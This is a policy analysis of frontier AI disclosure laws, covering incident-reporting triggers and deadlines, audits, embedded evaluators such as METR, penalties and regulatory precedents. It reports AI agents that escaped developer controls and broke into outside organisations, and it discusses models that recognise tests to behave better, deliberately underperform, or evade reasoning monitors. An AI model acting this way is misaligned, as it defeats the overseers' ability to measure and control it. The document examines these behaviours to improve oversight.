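California's three harm-based categories are of little use because they apply only after the harm has happened, and the state would probably hear about a death from the news anyway. The deception category can apply earlier, but the developer must first judge what a model's behavior demonstrates about catastrophic risk, which may take a long investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to produce this kind of information, so a law shouldn't require developers to have it before a report is due.

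LawAI recommends basing incident reports on events that people can observe. A developer would report whenever someone stole or altered the weights of an unreleased model, a model got around its developer's controls, a model carried out a cyberattack on its own, or critical infrastructure suffered damage, whether or not anyone was hurt. All five break-ins would qualify. LawAI would also apply the duty to every general-purpose model a frontier developer has, so the duty wouldn't depend on how much compute was used to train a particular model.

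If the trigger for incident reporting is too sensitive, it could produce too many reports to be useful. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving AI. In its later search, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and marked 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for closer review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A state office would learn less from receiving every marked transcript than from receiving four good reports.

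A law can avoid this by sorting events by urgency. Thefts of weights and break-ins at other organizations would need separate reports within days. Near misses, such as an agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed, could go into a quarterly list with the number of each kind and a few examples. LawAI would add anything else the developer considers important to public safety. That would cover events the law didn't anticipate, but it would also give developers a reason to avoid judging whether an event is important.

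Any list of triggers will go out of date, so somebody needs the power to change it. California's legislature wrote its four categories into the statute. Governor Newsom has ordered officials to recommend a new definition, but only the legislature can adopt one. New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, including requirements for what a developer must submit after an incident.

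### When the deadline starts

Suppose California's law had covered any model that got around its developer's controls. If its 15-day reporting period had started when OpenAI's team first noticed the agents' activity in late May, a report would have been due by mid-June, about a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. If the period had started when the company linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August. The choice of start date changes the deadline by about seven weeks, so it matters much more than whether a state allows 15 days or 72 hours.

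A law should therefore specify whose knowledge counts. It could start the reporting period when any employee responsible for running or monitoring a model learns the facts, which would push companies to pass warnings up quickly. It should also require companies to look for incidents, because a reporting period that begins at discovery never starts for a company that doesn't check its records. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. LawAI recommends requiring companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

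Early reports will contain mistakes. On 30 July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than failures of the models' values, because Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. By September the company concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. An official who read only the July account might have concluded that fixing the network would solve the problem.

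The EU's Code of Practice requires several reports on each incident. The first is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Updates follow at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. This seems better than a single deadline, since engineers can send a short notice while they are still containing the problem and explain the causes later.

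The final report should contain much more than California's four items. OpenAI's test had 898 exercises, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on their message board. A "short and plain statement" could easily leave out that fact, which another developer could use immediately by removing impossible tasks or giving its models a safe way to stop.

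### Protecting those who report

Both companies volunteered their accounts. California's attorney general then opened an investigation into OpenAI, and members of Congress demanded its records. The investigation may well be justified, but competitors that say nothing avoid such attention, so voluntary reporting tends to put the more open companies at a disadvantage. Mandatory reporting helps, though a company can still describe events so that they fall just outside the definition.

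Aviation faced the same problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach, but United had warned only its own pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting program the next year. Pilots distrusted it, because the FAA could also suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting reports and created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything they think unsafe. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, look for hazards and send alerts to whoever can fix them.

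A pilot who files a report with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System within 10 days of breaking a rule can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots who have broken the rules in the previous five years. The system now receives about 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. NASA warns that the number of reports doesn't measure how often a hazard occurs, because people choose whether to report it. Flying has become much safer since the system began, but many other changes contributed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reports.

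Two features of aviation's reporting system would transfer well to AI. A body without enforcement powers could receive reports of near misses, and a developer that reported one promptly could be safe from penalties for it. As in aviation, the protection shouldn't cover incidents that cause harm, or companies could use a report to excuse negligence. The EU's Code of Practice takes a small step in this direction by stating that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. A system like aviation's would also take reports from individual engineers, who may notice things their managers would prefer to leave out.

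NASA's alerts would be harder to copy, because SB 53 lets officials share incident reports within government but not with other developers that have the same weakness. LawAI recommends sending those developers confidential alerts, which would prevent a warning from staying inside one company, as United's did in 1974.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order covered both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. A company had one day to report a crash after learning that it involved a death, a trip to the hospital, a deployed airbag, a towed vehicle, or a pedestrian or cyclist. A crash counted if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so nobody had to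 decide first whether the software was to blame.

NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, April 2023 and June 2025. The 2025 version gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes and excluded minor crashes with $1,000 or less in property damage. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes just because a vehicle needed towing. NHTSA had started with broad, fast reporting and narrowed it after four years of experience, without waiting for Congress. An agency that starts broad can see which reports it doesn't use, without having to guess what it would have learned from reports it never received.

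The agency publishes the reports with company names and has acted on very small numbers of them. In October 2024 it opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after four reported crashes in which the company's "Full Self-Driving" software was on and glare, fog or dust had reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The four crashes were enough to show a pattern, though far too few to calculate a reliable rate.

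The totals were much less informative. In the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and 273 of them, about 70%, involved Teslas. But Tesla had far more cars using such systems than most of its competitors. Its cars also sent crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers had to wait for a customer to complain. NHTSA warned readers not to use the figures to compare companies.

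### Why counts need a measure of exposure

To compare companies, officials need to know how many opportunities each had for something to go wrong. For cars, this is usually measured in miles driven. For AI agents, it could be measured in hours run, with hours in risky settings such as hacking tests counted separately.

Ranking companies by reported incidents can make a safer company look worse, partly because it notices more of its incidents. Suppose company A reports 12 incidents in a year over 60 million hours of agent operation, and company B reports four over 5 million hours. A reports three times as many incidents, but B's rate is four times as high, at 0.8 per million hours compared with A's 0.2. If A also notices 80% of its incidents while B notices only 20%, the true numbers are 15 and 20, and B's rate is 16 times as high.

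Trends in incident counts can mislead in the same way. If incidents double while use grows fivefold, the rate per use has fallen by 60%. The public still suffers twice as many incidents, so officials need both the count and the rate.

An incident rate also depends on the choice of exposure measure. Anthropic's first search found six runs with break-ins among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or one in about 23,500. After the wider search, the total was seven runs among roughly 481 million transcripts, or one in about 69 million. The models hadn't become safer between the two searches. The first rate is a better measure of the danger, because in most of the transcripts behind the second, Claude had no comparable opportunity to break into anything.

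California's yearly anonymized summaries of incidents begin in 2027, and New York's begin in January 2028. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the reports California's legislators see may be redacted. The California summary covers only events that meet the statutory definition, so if the Office of Emergency Services keeps to its view of the Hugging Face attack, its first summary could omit the best-known AI incident of 2026. SB 53 doesn't require developers to tell the state how much they use their models, so if the number of incidents rises in 2028, officials may not be able to tell whether the models have become more dangerous or companies are using them more.

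## Checking that disclosures are complete and true

Developers supply nearly all the information California receives under SB 53, and their disclosures can be incomplete or misleading in four ways. A company may publish nothing, make promises too vague to check, make a statement that its own records contradict, or accurately report a test that doesn't measure what it should. Officials can find a missing document by checking companies' websites, but finding a faulty test usually requires examining the model or the company's records.

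### When companies publish nothing

New York City's law on hiring software shows that even a missing report can be hard to interpret. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools to hire or promote people to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for racial and gender bias. They must also post the audit report and include a notice with the job listing. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

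Wright and colleagues couldn't treat the other 373 employers' missing reports as violations. Some of these employers may not use such software, and the law gives employers a lot of discretion to decide whether their software counts.

The city did little to find out which employers were breaking the law. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed its enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's summary. The city had received only two complaints in two years, probably because applicants rarely know that software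 has screened them. Investigators called the city's complaint line 12 times about the law, and operators sent only three calls to the right place. The city has since agreed to train its staff and review more employers without waiting for complaints.

A frontier AI law should be easier to police, because it covers only a handful of well-known companies. But AI developers also decide for themselves whether they are covered, using computing records that only they hold. A state could require every company that spends heavily on AI to file a signed statement of its largest training run, even if that run was below the threshold. Any such company that filed nothing would then clearly be breaking the law.

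### Promises too vague to check

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies on how much they commit to in their safety frameworks. The 65 weighted criteria cover how each company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. For each score, they published their reasoning and the passages they relied on, so a company or an official can check it.

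Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%. The gap was widest for governance, where combining the best practices would give a score of 75%, compared with a median of 20%. A regulator could therefore require much more precise frameworks without inventing any new practices.

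Many of the promises leave the important decisions open. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured their risk against what competitors' models already made possible, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together. Some companies also weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

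The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from a risk management framework that one of them had helped write and that draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored whether a commitment existed, not how good it was or whether the company kept it.

Their study came out before SB 53 took effect, so it doesn't measure compliance with the act. Compliance will be hard to measure while frameworks stay vague, because a company that promised to delay a release "where appropriate" can always say a delay wasn't appropriate. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would violate a framework. In August 2026 the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee still couldn't tell whether any company was complying with the act.

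### Statements that a company's records contradict

The best evidence about inaccurate reports comes from Anthropic, mainly because it let the evaluator METR read its private material. The errors METR found don't show that Anthropic's reports are less accurate than those of companies that don't give outsiders this access.

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covered whether Anthropic's models could automate research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff on how they used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarizing the results. METR also thought the survey was too small and poorly framed. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

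A more important discrepancy appeared in August. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

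The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

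Anthropic's public statement probably didn't violate SB 53. The act prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the estimate of 1.97 was below the threshold of two. Even so, the public learned that the estimate was below the threshold but not that the company thought the true figure might be above it. Someone would have needed both versions to discover the omission.

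A company can also publish something wrong because it hasn't noticed a problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, points out that Anthropic disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The company then revised its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Nobody had lied, so a penalty for lying wouldn't have corrected the earlier rating any sooner.

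### METR's estimate and the missing evidence

METR published its broader findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. It did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models.

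Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase, and other causes, such as hiring, for the rest.

The public part of the evidence relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, such as a different spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

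Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. From the public models alone, a reader could reasonably have concluded that ability jumped once in spring 2026 and then improved at its old rate. Reports published only when a model goes on sale would therefore have hidden part of the trend.

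Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR could state its main conclusions freely and indicate where redactions affected them, but it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

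Outsiders can still check whether the conclusion is plausible. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, asks how much faster the researchers must be working. Suppose growth in training compute and better algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must contribute three units, triple their old contribution, to double the total to four. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

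Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, then in a common economic model the speed of research is proportional to the square root of their product. With computing power fixed, doubling the speed takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find over time. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

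The two figures are close, but both are uncertain. The staff figure comes from emoji votes on Slack, which METR treated as very loose evidence, and different assumptions could easily change Cotra's figure to five or twenty. A check like this can expose an absurd claim, but it can't replace the missing records.

### Honest reports of faulty tests

A company or evaluator can report a test accurately and still leave readers with little idea of what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR reported that it couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities with these tasks and would need to build harder ones. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities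 most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Anthropic had the same problem in August, when its best task-based tests of automated research were no longer hard enough. Its risk assessment had to depend more on staff surveys, expert judgment and internal measures of progress. Outsiders can't rerun these the way they can rerun a public test, so independent access becomes more important as models improve.

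#### Models that recognize tests

Tests of a model's behavior can also mislead because the model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as an invented company name or an unusually convenient chance to misbehave, and behave better than it otherwise would. The published result then doesn't show how the model acts when it hasn't detected a test, which is what the public needs to know.

Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 10% of the situations it treats as real, and never in those it identifies as tests. If it identifies 90% of tests, the company will observe harmful actions in 1% of all tests. If its successor behaves the same way but identifies 99% of tests, the company will observe them in 0.1%. The second report would seem to show a tenfold improvement in safety, although both models are equally dangerous in use. The same can happen with tests of ability if a model deliberately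 does badly on those it recognizes.

Developers' own documents from 2026 show that this is a practical concern. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November, reported more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated. The model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes. The company's chief scientist has acknowledged that such awareness may explain Fable 5.2's good behavior scores.

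Behavior tests are still useful despite these findings, since a model that misbehaves even when it has recognized a test has a serious problem. But good results need support from other evidence. Evaluators can compare a model's behavior in tests with records of ordinary use, or search its internal activations for signs that it has recognized a test. Both require the company's cooperation. At a minimum, a report should state how often the model seemed to recognize the test and whether it behaved differently when it did.

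### What each check can find

| Check | Most useful for finding | Likely to miss | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | False statements and hidden incidents | Problems that no employee has noticed | Mostly the employee, who risks a career |
| Government testing | Understated abilities and weak safeguards | What happens inside the company | Taxpayers |
| Yearly audits | Missing documents and broken promises | Vague promises and poor tests that the framework allows | The developer |
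| Embedded evaluators | Claims that private records contradict, and faulty tests | Anything the company won't show them | Donors, the developer or the state, depending on the arrangement |

Whistleblowers are the government's cheapest source of information, and sometimes its only one. An outside auditor who visits once a year may never learn that a manager had a bad result left out, but the engineer who ran the test will know. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a violation or a serious danger. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company.

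The final act covers only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who works on training software might notice a false claim about safety and not be covered. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of a statute, but it is less helpful to someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. A vague framework widens this gap because fewer of the company's actions can violate it. New York offers even less help. CSIS lists its RAISE Act among the few frontier AI measures without whistleblower protections.

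Government testers can directly check a developer's claims about its model. They can also use classified knowledge of weapons that a private auditor wouldn't have. But the federal agreements to test models are voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can withdraw. Testers who have a model for a few weeks also learn little about how the company uses it internally. Government testing would be much more useful to state officials if they could see the results.

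### Audits and who chooses the auditor

Of the three states, only Illinois will require audits, which will be yearly and start in 2028. According to CSIS, New York dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act, and California dropped one from SB 53. The EU's AI Act doesn't require third-party evaluations either.

An auditor in Illinois will mainly compare a developer's conduct with its own framework. That should work well for a specific promise, such as running a certain test before every release, because the auditor can ask for the records. But the comparison won't show whether the test was good. New York City's hiring law has the same weakness. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore examine the same product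 and reach different conclusions while both following the rules.

The developer will also pay the auditor, which may discourage the auditor from reporting problems. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had long had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. These auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues changed the system for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the factories cut their pollution.

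The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the new method of payment. Judging an AI model is also much harder than measuring smoke. But a state could easily adopt the same design by charging developers a fee, choosing the auditors itself and having someone repeat a sample of their work.

#### California's two audit laws

California passed two laws on AI auditing in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires a developer to have an audit, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, though the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* could suggest that they do.

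From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems to join a state registry and meet standards for independence and reporting. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of auditors called independent verification organizations. By 1 May 2027, the state must publish the criteria for joining this tier.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill before it passed, explains how the two tiers would work. A new commission would write minimum standards for checking whether a system complies with state law, and advanced standards for checking whether it is substantially safer than the law requires. The commission would review both sets of standards every year and set procedures for suspending auditors for reasons such as conflicts of interest or material misstatements in their reports.

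Developers have some reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone later sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit under SB 813 will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability. A careful company may therefore want one to show a court, and a large customer or an insurer could insist on one, but a careless company can decline. The laws may still prove valuable if California later makes audits mandatory, which state officials have been studying, because the standards and the qualified auditors would already exist.

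### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's work with Anthropic intensified in the second half of 2026, and Anthropic gave up some of its control over what METR could publish.

| METR's work | What Anthropic provided | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days with the model | It could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text |
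| Review of the August report's section on misalignment, October | Its internal risk report only | It could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| Assessment of AI acceleration, November | Eleven weeks of access to internal records and staff | It could redact confidential information, and METR could disclose that it had |

METR (2026) explained the terms of the September evaluation in a note on independence, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) did the same for the October review. Such notes matter because readers can't judge a favorable conclusion without knowing whether the company could have blocked an unfavorable one.

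Anthropic made the closer relationship formal on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*. It gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

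Embedded evaluators can find problems that an ordinary audit would probably miss, such as the gap between the two versions of Anthropic's August report, where the public version contained nothing for an auditor to correct. They can also notice that a test has become too easy, or that a company has begun to rely on a model it hasn't mentioned publicly.

METR has less power than a bank examiner, though. The law entitles an examiner to see a bank's records, the bank can't end the arrangement, and the examiner's agency can order changes. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR took no payment for the November assessment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, which removes one conflict of interest. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to soften its criticism. National banks pay fees for their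 supervision but don't choose their examiners, and AI developers could do the same.

Finding enough evaluators with the right skills and no ties to the companies would be much harder than paying them. METR's assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's time. If evaluators spent that long every year on each of four major dangers at each of ten developers, the work would take about 1,100 weeks a year, or roughly 23 full-time people.

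It would also help if the same evaluators worked at several companies, because evaluators who see several companies' records can notice when one company has an unusually weak test. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside companies could escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, none of the four companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

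In June, Anthropic itself proposed that the law require independent evaluators. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the evaluators would read unredacted risk reports, use the developer's most capable models, judge whether its redactions were appropriate, and publish their disagreements with the company. They would still have to keep trade secrets confidential, so the public might not have seen much more of METR's evidence. Mowshowitz instead supports having Congress subpoena the company and see the full report.

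### Whether the penalties deter

SB 53's penalties apply to missing documents, false statements and broken promises, but not to a poor test that the developer describes honestly.

The maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, less than even the smallest of these companies takes in on an average day. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. The attorney general could seek several penalties for several violations, but ten of them would still cost that company less than two hours of revenue.

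The company also has to consider its chance of being caught. Suppose it could gain $5 million by leaving a bad result out of a report, with a 10% chance of being discovered and fined $1 million. The expected penalty is $100,000, so a company that weighed only the fine against the gain would leave the result out. The fine would have to exceed $50 million to deter it. If evaluators inside the company raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a fine above $10 million would be enough. Better checking can therefore make up for weaker penalties, but only to a point, because a $1 million fine wouldn't outweigh a $5 million gain even if discovery were certain.

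The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, so it grows with the company. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, it would be $1.5 billion, enough to deter the same omission even if the chance of discovery were below 1%.

Besides fines, the risk of losing customers, employees and the goodwill of legislators discourages developers from publishing false safety reports. Companies that sell shares to the public face a larger legal risk, because investors can sue over a materially misleading registration statement and recover their losses. Anthropic, which was preparing such a sale in late 2026, told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment came out, it amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The timing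 doesn't show whether METR, the company's lawyers or new internal results prompted the change, but the amended filing gave investors a clearer statement than the public had received in August.

Penalties also depend on officials willing to impose them. New York City officials found one problem where the comptroller's staff found 17, so employers had little reason to worry about a fine of any size. California's most prominent step so far is its attorney general's investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had already disclosed that incident voluntarily, so the investigation won't show whether the state can catch a company that stays silent.

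## Turning disclosed evidence into binding rules

SB 53 does not require California to act on a developer's report, however alarming it is. For the evidence to lead to a safety rule, someone with the legal power to make one has to read it and decide that it justifies the rule. Governments have relied on disclosure first in food, chemicals, supply chains and finance, and binding rules followed only some of the time.

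### Trans fat

Food manufacturers used to treat vegetable oil with hydrogen so that it stayed solid and kept longer. The process produces trans fat. In 1990 two Dutch researchers, Ronald Mensink and Martijn Katan, found that trans fat raised harmful cholesterol and lowered protective cholesterol. An advocacy group petitioned the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1994 to require trans fat labeling. The FDA issued the labeling rule in July 2003, and it took effect in January 2006.

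Many food companies changed their recipes to avoid printing a high trans fat figure on their labels. The FDA estimated that the average adult's trans fat intake from partially hydrogenated oils fell from 4.6 grams a day in 2003 to about 1 gram in 2012. Government scientists also measured trans fat in the blood of white American adults and found 58% less in 2009 than in 2000. Labels weren't the only cause, since New York City voted in 2006 to restrict trans fat in restaurants and other places followed. The labeling rules also let companies list a serving with less than half a gram as zero, so someone who ate four servings with 0.4 grams each would eat 1.6 grams without knowing it.

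In June 2015 the FDA determined that partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, were no longer "generally recognized as safe", and gave companies three years to remove them. It could do this without a new law because, under a 1958 statute, an ingredient can skip FDA approval only while qualified experts agree that it is safe, and by then they no longer did. But the agency acted only after pressure from Fred Kummerow, a biochemist who had studied these fats since the 1950s. He petitioned for a ban in 2009 and sued in August 2013 because the FDA hadn't answered. It published a tentative decision three months later.

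The case against trans fat came from medical research, most of it older than the label. The label mainly showed that companies could do without partially hydrogenated oils. By 2015 most of them already had, which made a ban much cheaper and left fewer companies with a reason to fight it.

### Nanomaterials

Nanomaterials are made of particles usually less than 100 billionths of a meter across, and they can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. In 2006 Britain's environment department asked companies to volunteer information about the nanomaterials they made, and it received about a dozen submissions in two years. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started a similar program in January 2008. After a year, 29 companies and trade associations had reported on 123 materials, and only four companies had agreed to help produce new safety data. The EPA estimated that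 about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market had not been reported.

Both governments learned more about voluntary reporting than about nanomaterials. Reporting drew attention to a company that would have lost nothing by keeping quiet.

France made reporting mandatory through a 2010 law, which grew out of a national consultation on the environment. Since 2013, anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial in a year has had to declare it. The first year brought more than 3,000 declarations, covering about 500,000 tonnes. The US EPA did not require reports until 2017, and then only once for each material.

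Companies took part once reporting was mandatory, but the French register has led to few restrictions. France did ban titanium dioxide, a white food coloring that contains some nanoparticles, from 2020, but only after a French experiment on rats and a safety agency's finding that it couldn't rule out harm. The register mostly records what companies make, how much and for what use, and a 2020 review by the agency that runs it found much of the data too poor for assessing risk. A list of AI models and their training compute would have the same limitation, because an inventory doesn't give officials enough information to write a safety rule.

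### Sustainability reporting in the EU

A 2014 EU directive required large listed companies, banks and insurers to report on the environment, their workers and human rights, starting with reports covering 2017. Many were hard to compare, and they didn't show that companies were looking for harm. Researchers working for the European Commission reported in 2020 that just over a third of the businesses in their survey checked for all human rights and environmental harms.

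In 2024 the EU adopted a due-diligence directive that required the largest companies to look for human rights and environmental harms in their own operations and supply chains and try to prevent them. Weak reporting was one argument for the directive, but the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh did more to create political demand for it. The collapse killed more than 1,100 people, many of whom made clothes for European brands. Some multinational companies also preferred a single European rule because France and Germany had already passed their own laws.

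In 2016 the German government set a target for at least half of German companies with more than 500 employees to have adequate human rights checks by 2020. The governing parties agreed in 2018 to legislate if companies missed the target. A government survey found that only 13% to 17% had them, and in 2021 parliament passed a law requiring human rights checks.

In February 2025, seven months after the EU's due-diligence directive took effect, the Commission proposed to weaken it. By December, negotiators had agreed to raise the employee threshold from 1,000 to 5,000, delay compliance until 2029 and drop the requirement for climate transition plans. No company had yet had to comply, so the changes couldn't have been a response to experience with the directive. Governments and businesses had become more worried about Europe's competitiveness. Germany's next coalition went further and agreed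 to abolish the German law. A trigger set in advance can therefore produce a rule without protecting it from later being weakened or repealed.

### US securities law

Before 1933, many American states let officials block the sale of investments they considered unfair or unsound. After the crash of 1929 and a Senate investigation into the banks, Congress chose disclosure instead in the Securities Act of 1933. Under the Act, a company may sell the public shares that are a bad investment if it describes them truthfully. It must file audited accounts and describe its risks, and investors can sue over material falsehoods.

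More than ninety years later, disclosure is still central to the system. Congress has also added rules on conduct, usually after an investigation or a scandal. In 1935 it ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission to study investment trusts, which pooled savers' money. Evidence of self-dealing from that study led to a 1940 act that limited how much the funds could borrow and whom they could trade with. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress added more rules in 2002, including requirements for independent audit committees, and created a regulator for auditors.

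Disclosure has lasted in finance partly because buyers take most of the risk and can demand a lower price in return. People killed in an epidemic that an AI model helped start would have had no chance to bargain over the risk, so the success of securities law is weak evidence that disclosure could be enough for frontier AI.

| Case | Disclosure | Binding rules | Main causes of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
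| Trans fat | Label from 2006 | Main source ruled out in 2015, with three years to comply | Medical evidence, an existing legal power, a petition and a lawsuit |
| Nanomaterials | Voluntary from 2006, mandatory in France from 2013 | Few | Low participation made reporting mandatory; animal research led to the French food ban |
| EU sustainability | Reports from the 2017 financial year | Due diligence adopted in 2024, cut back from 2025 | A disaster, national laws and weak voluntary practice; then fears about competitiveness |
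| US securities | From 1933 | Conduct rules added around disclosure | Official investigations and scandals |

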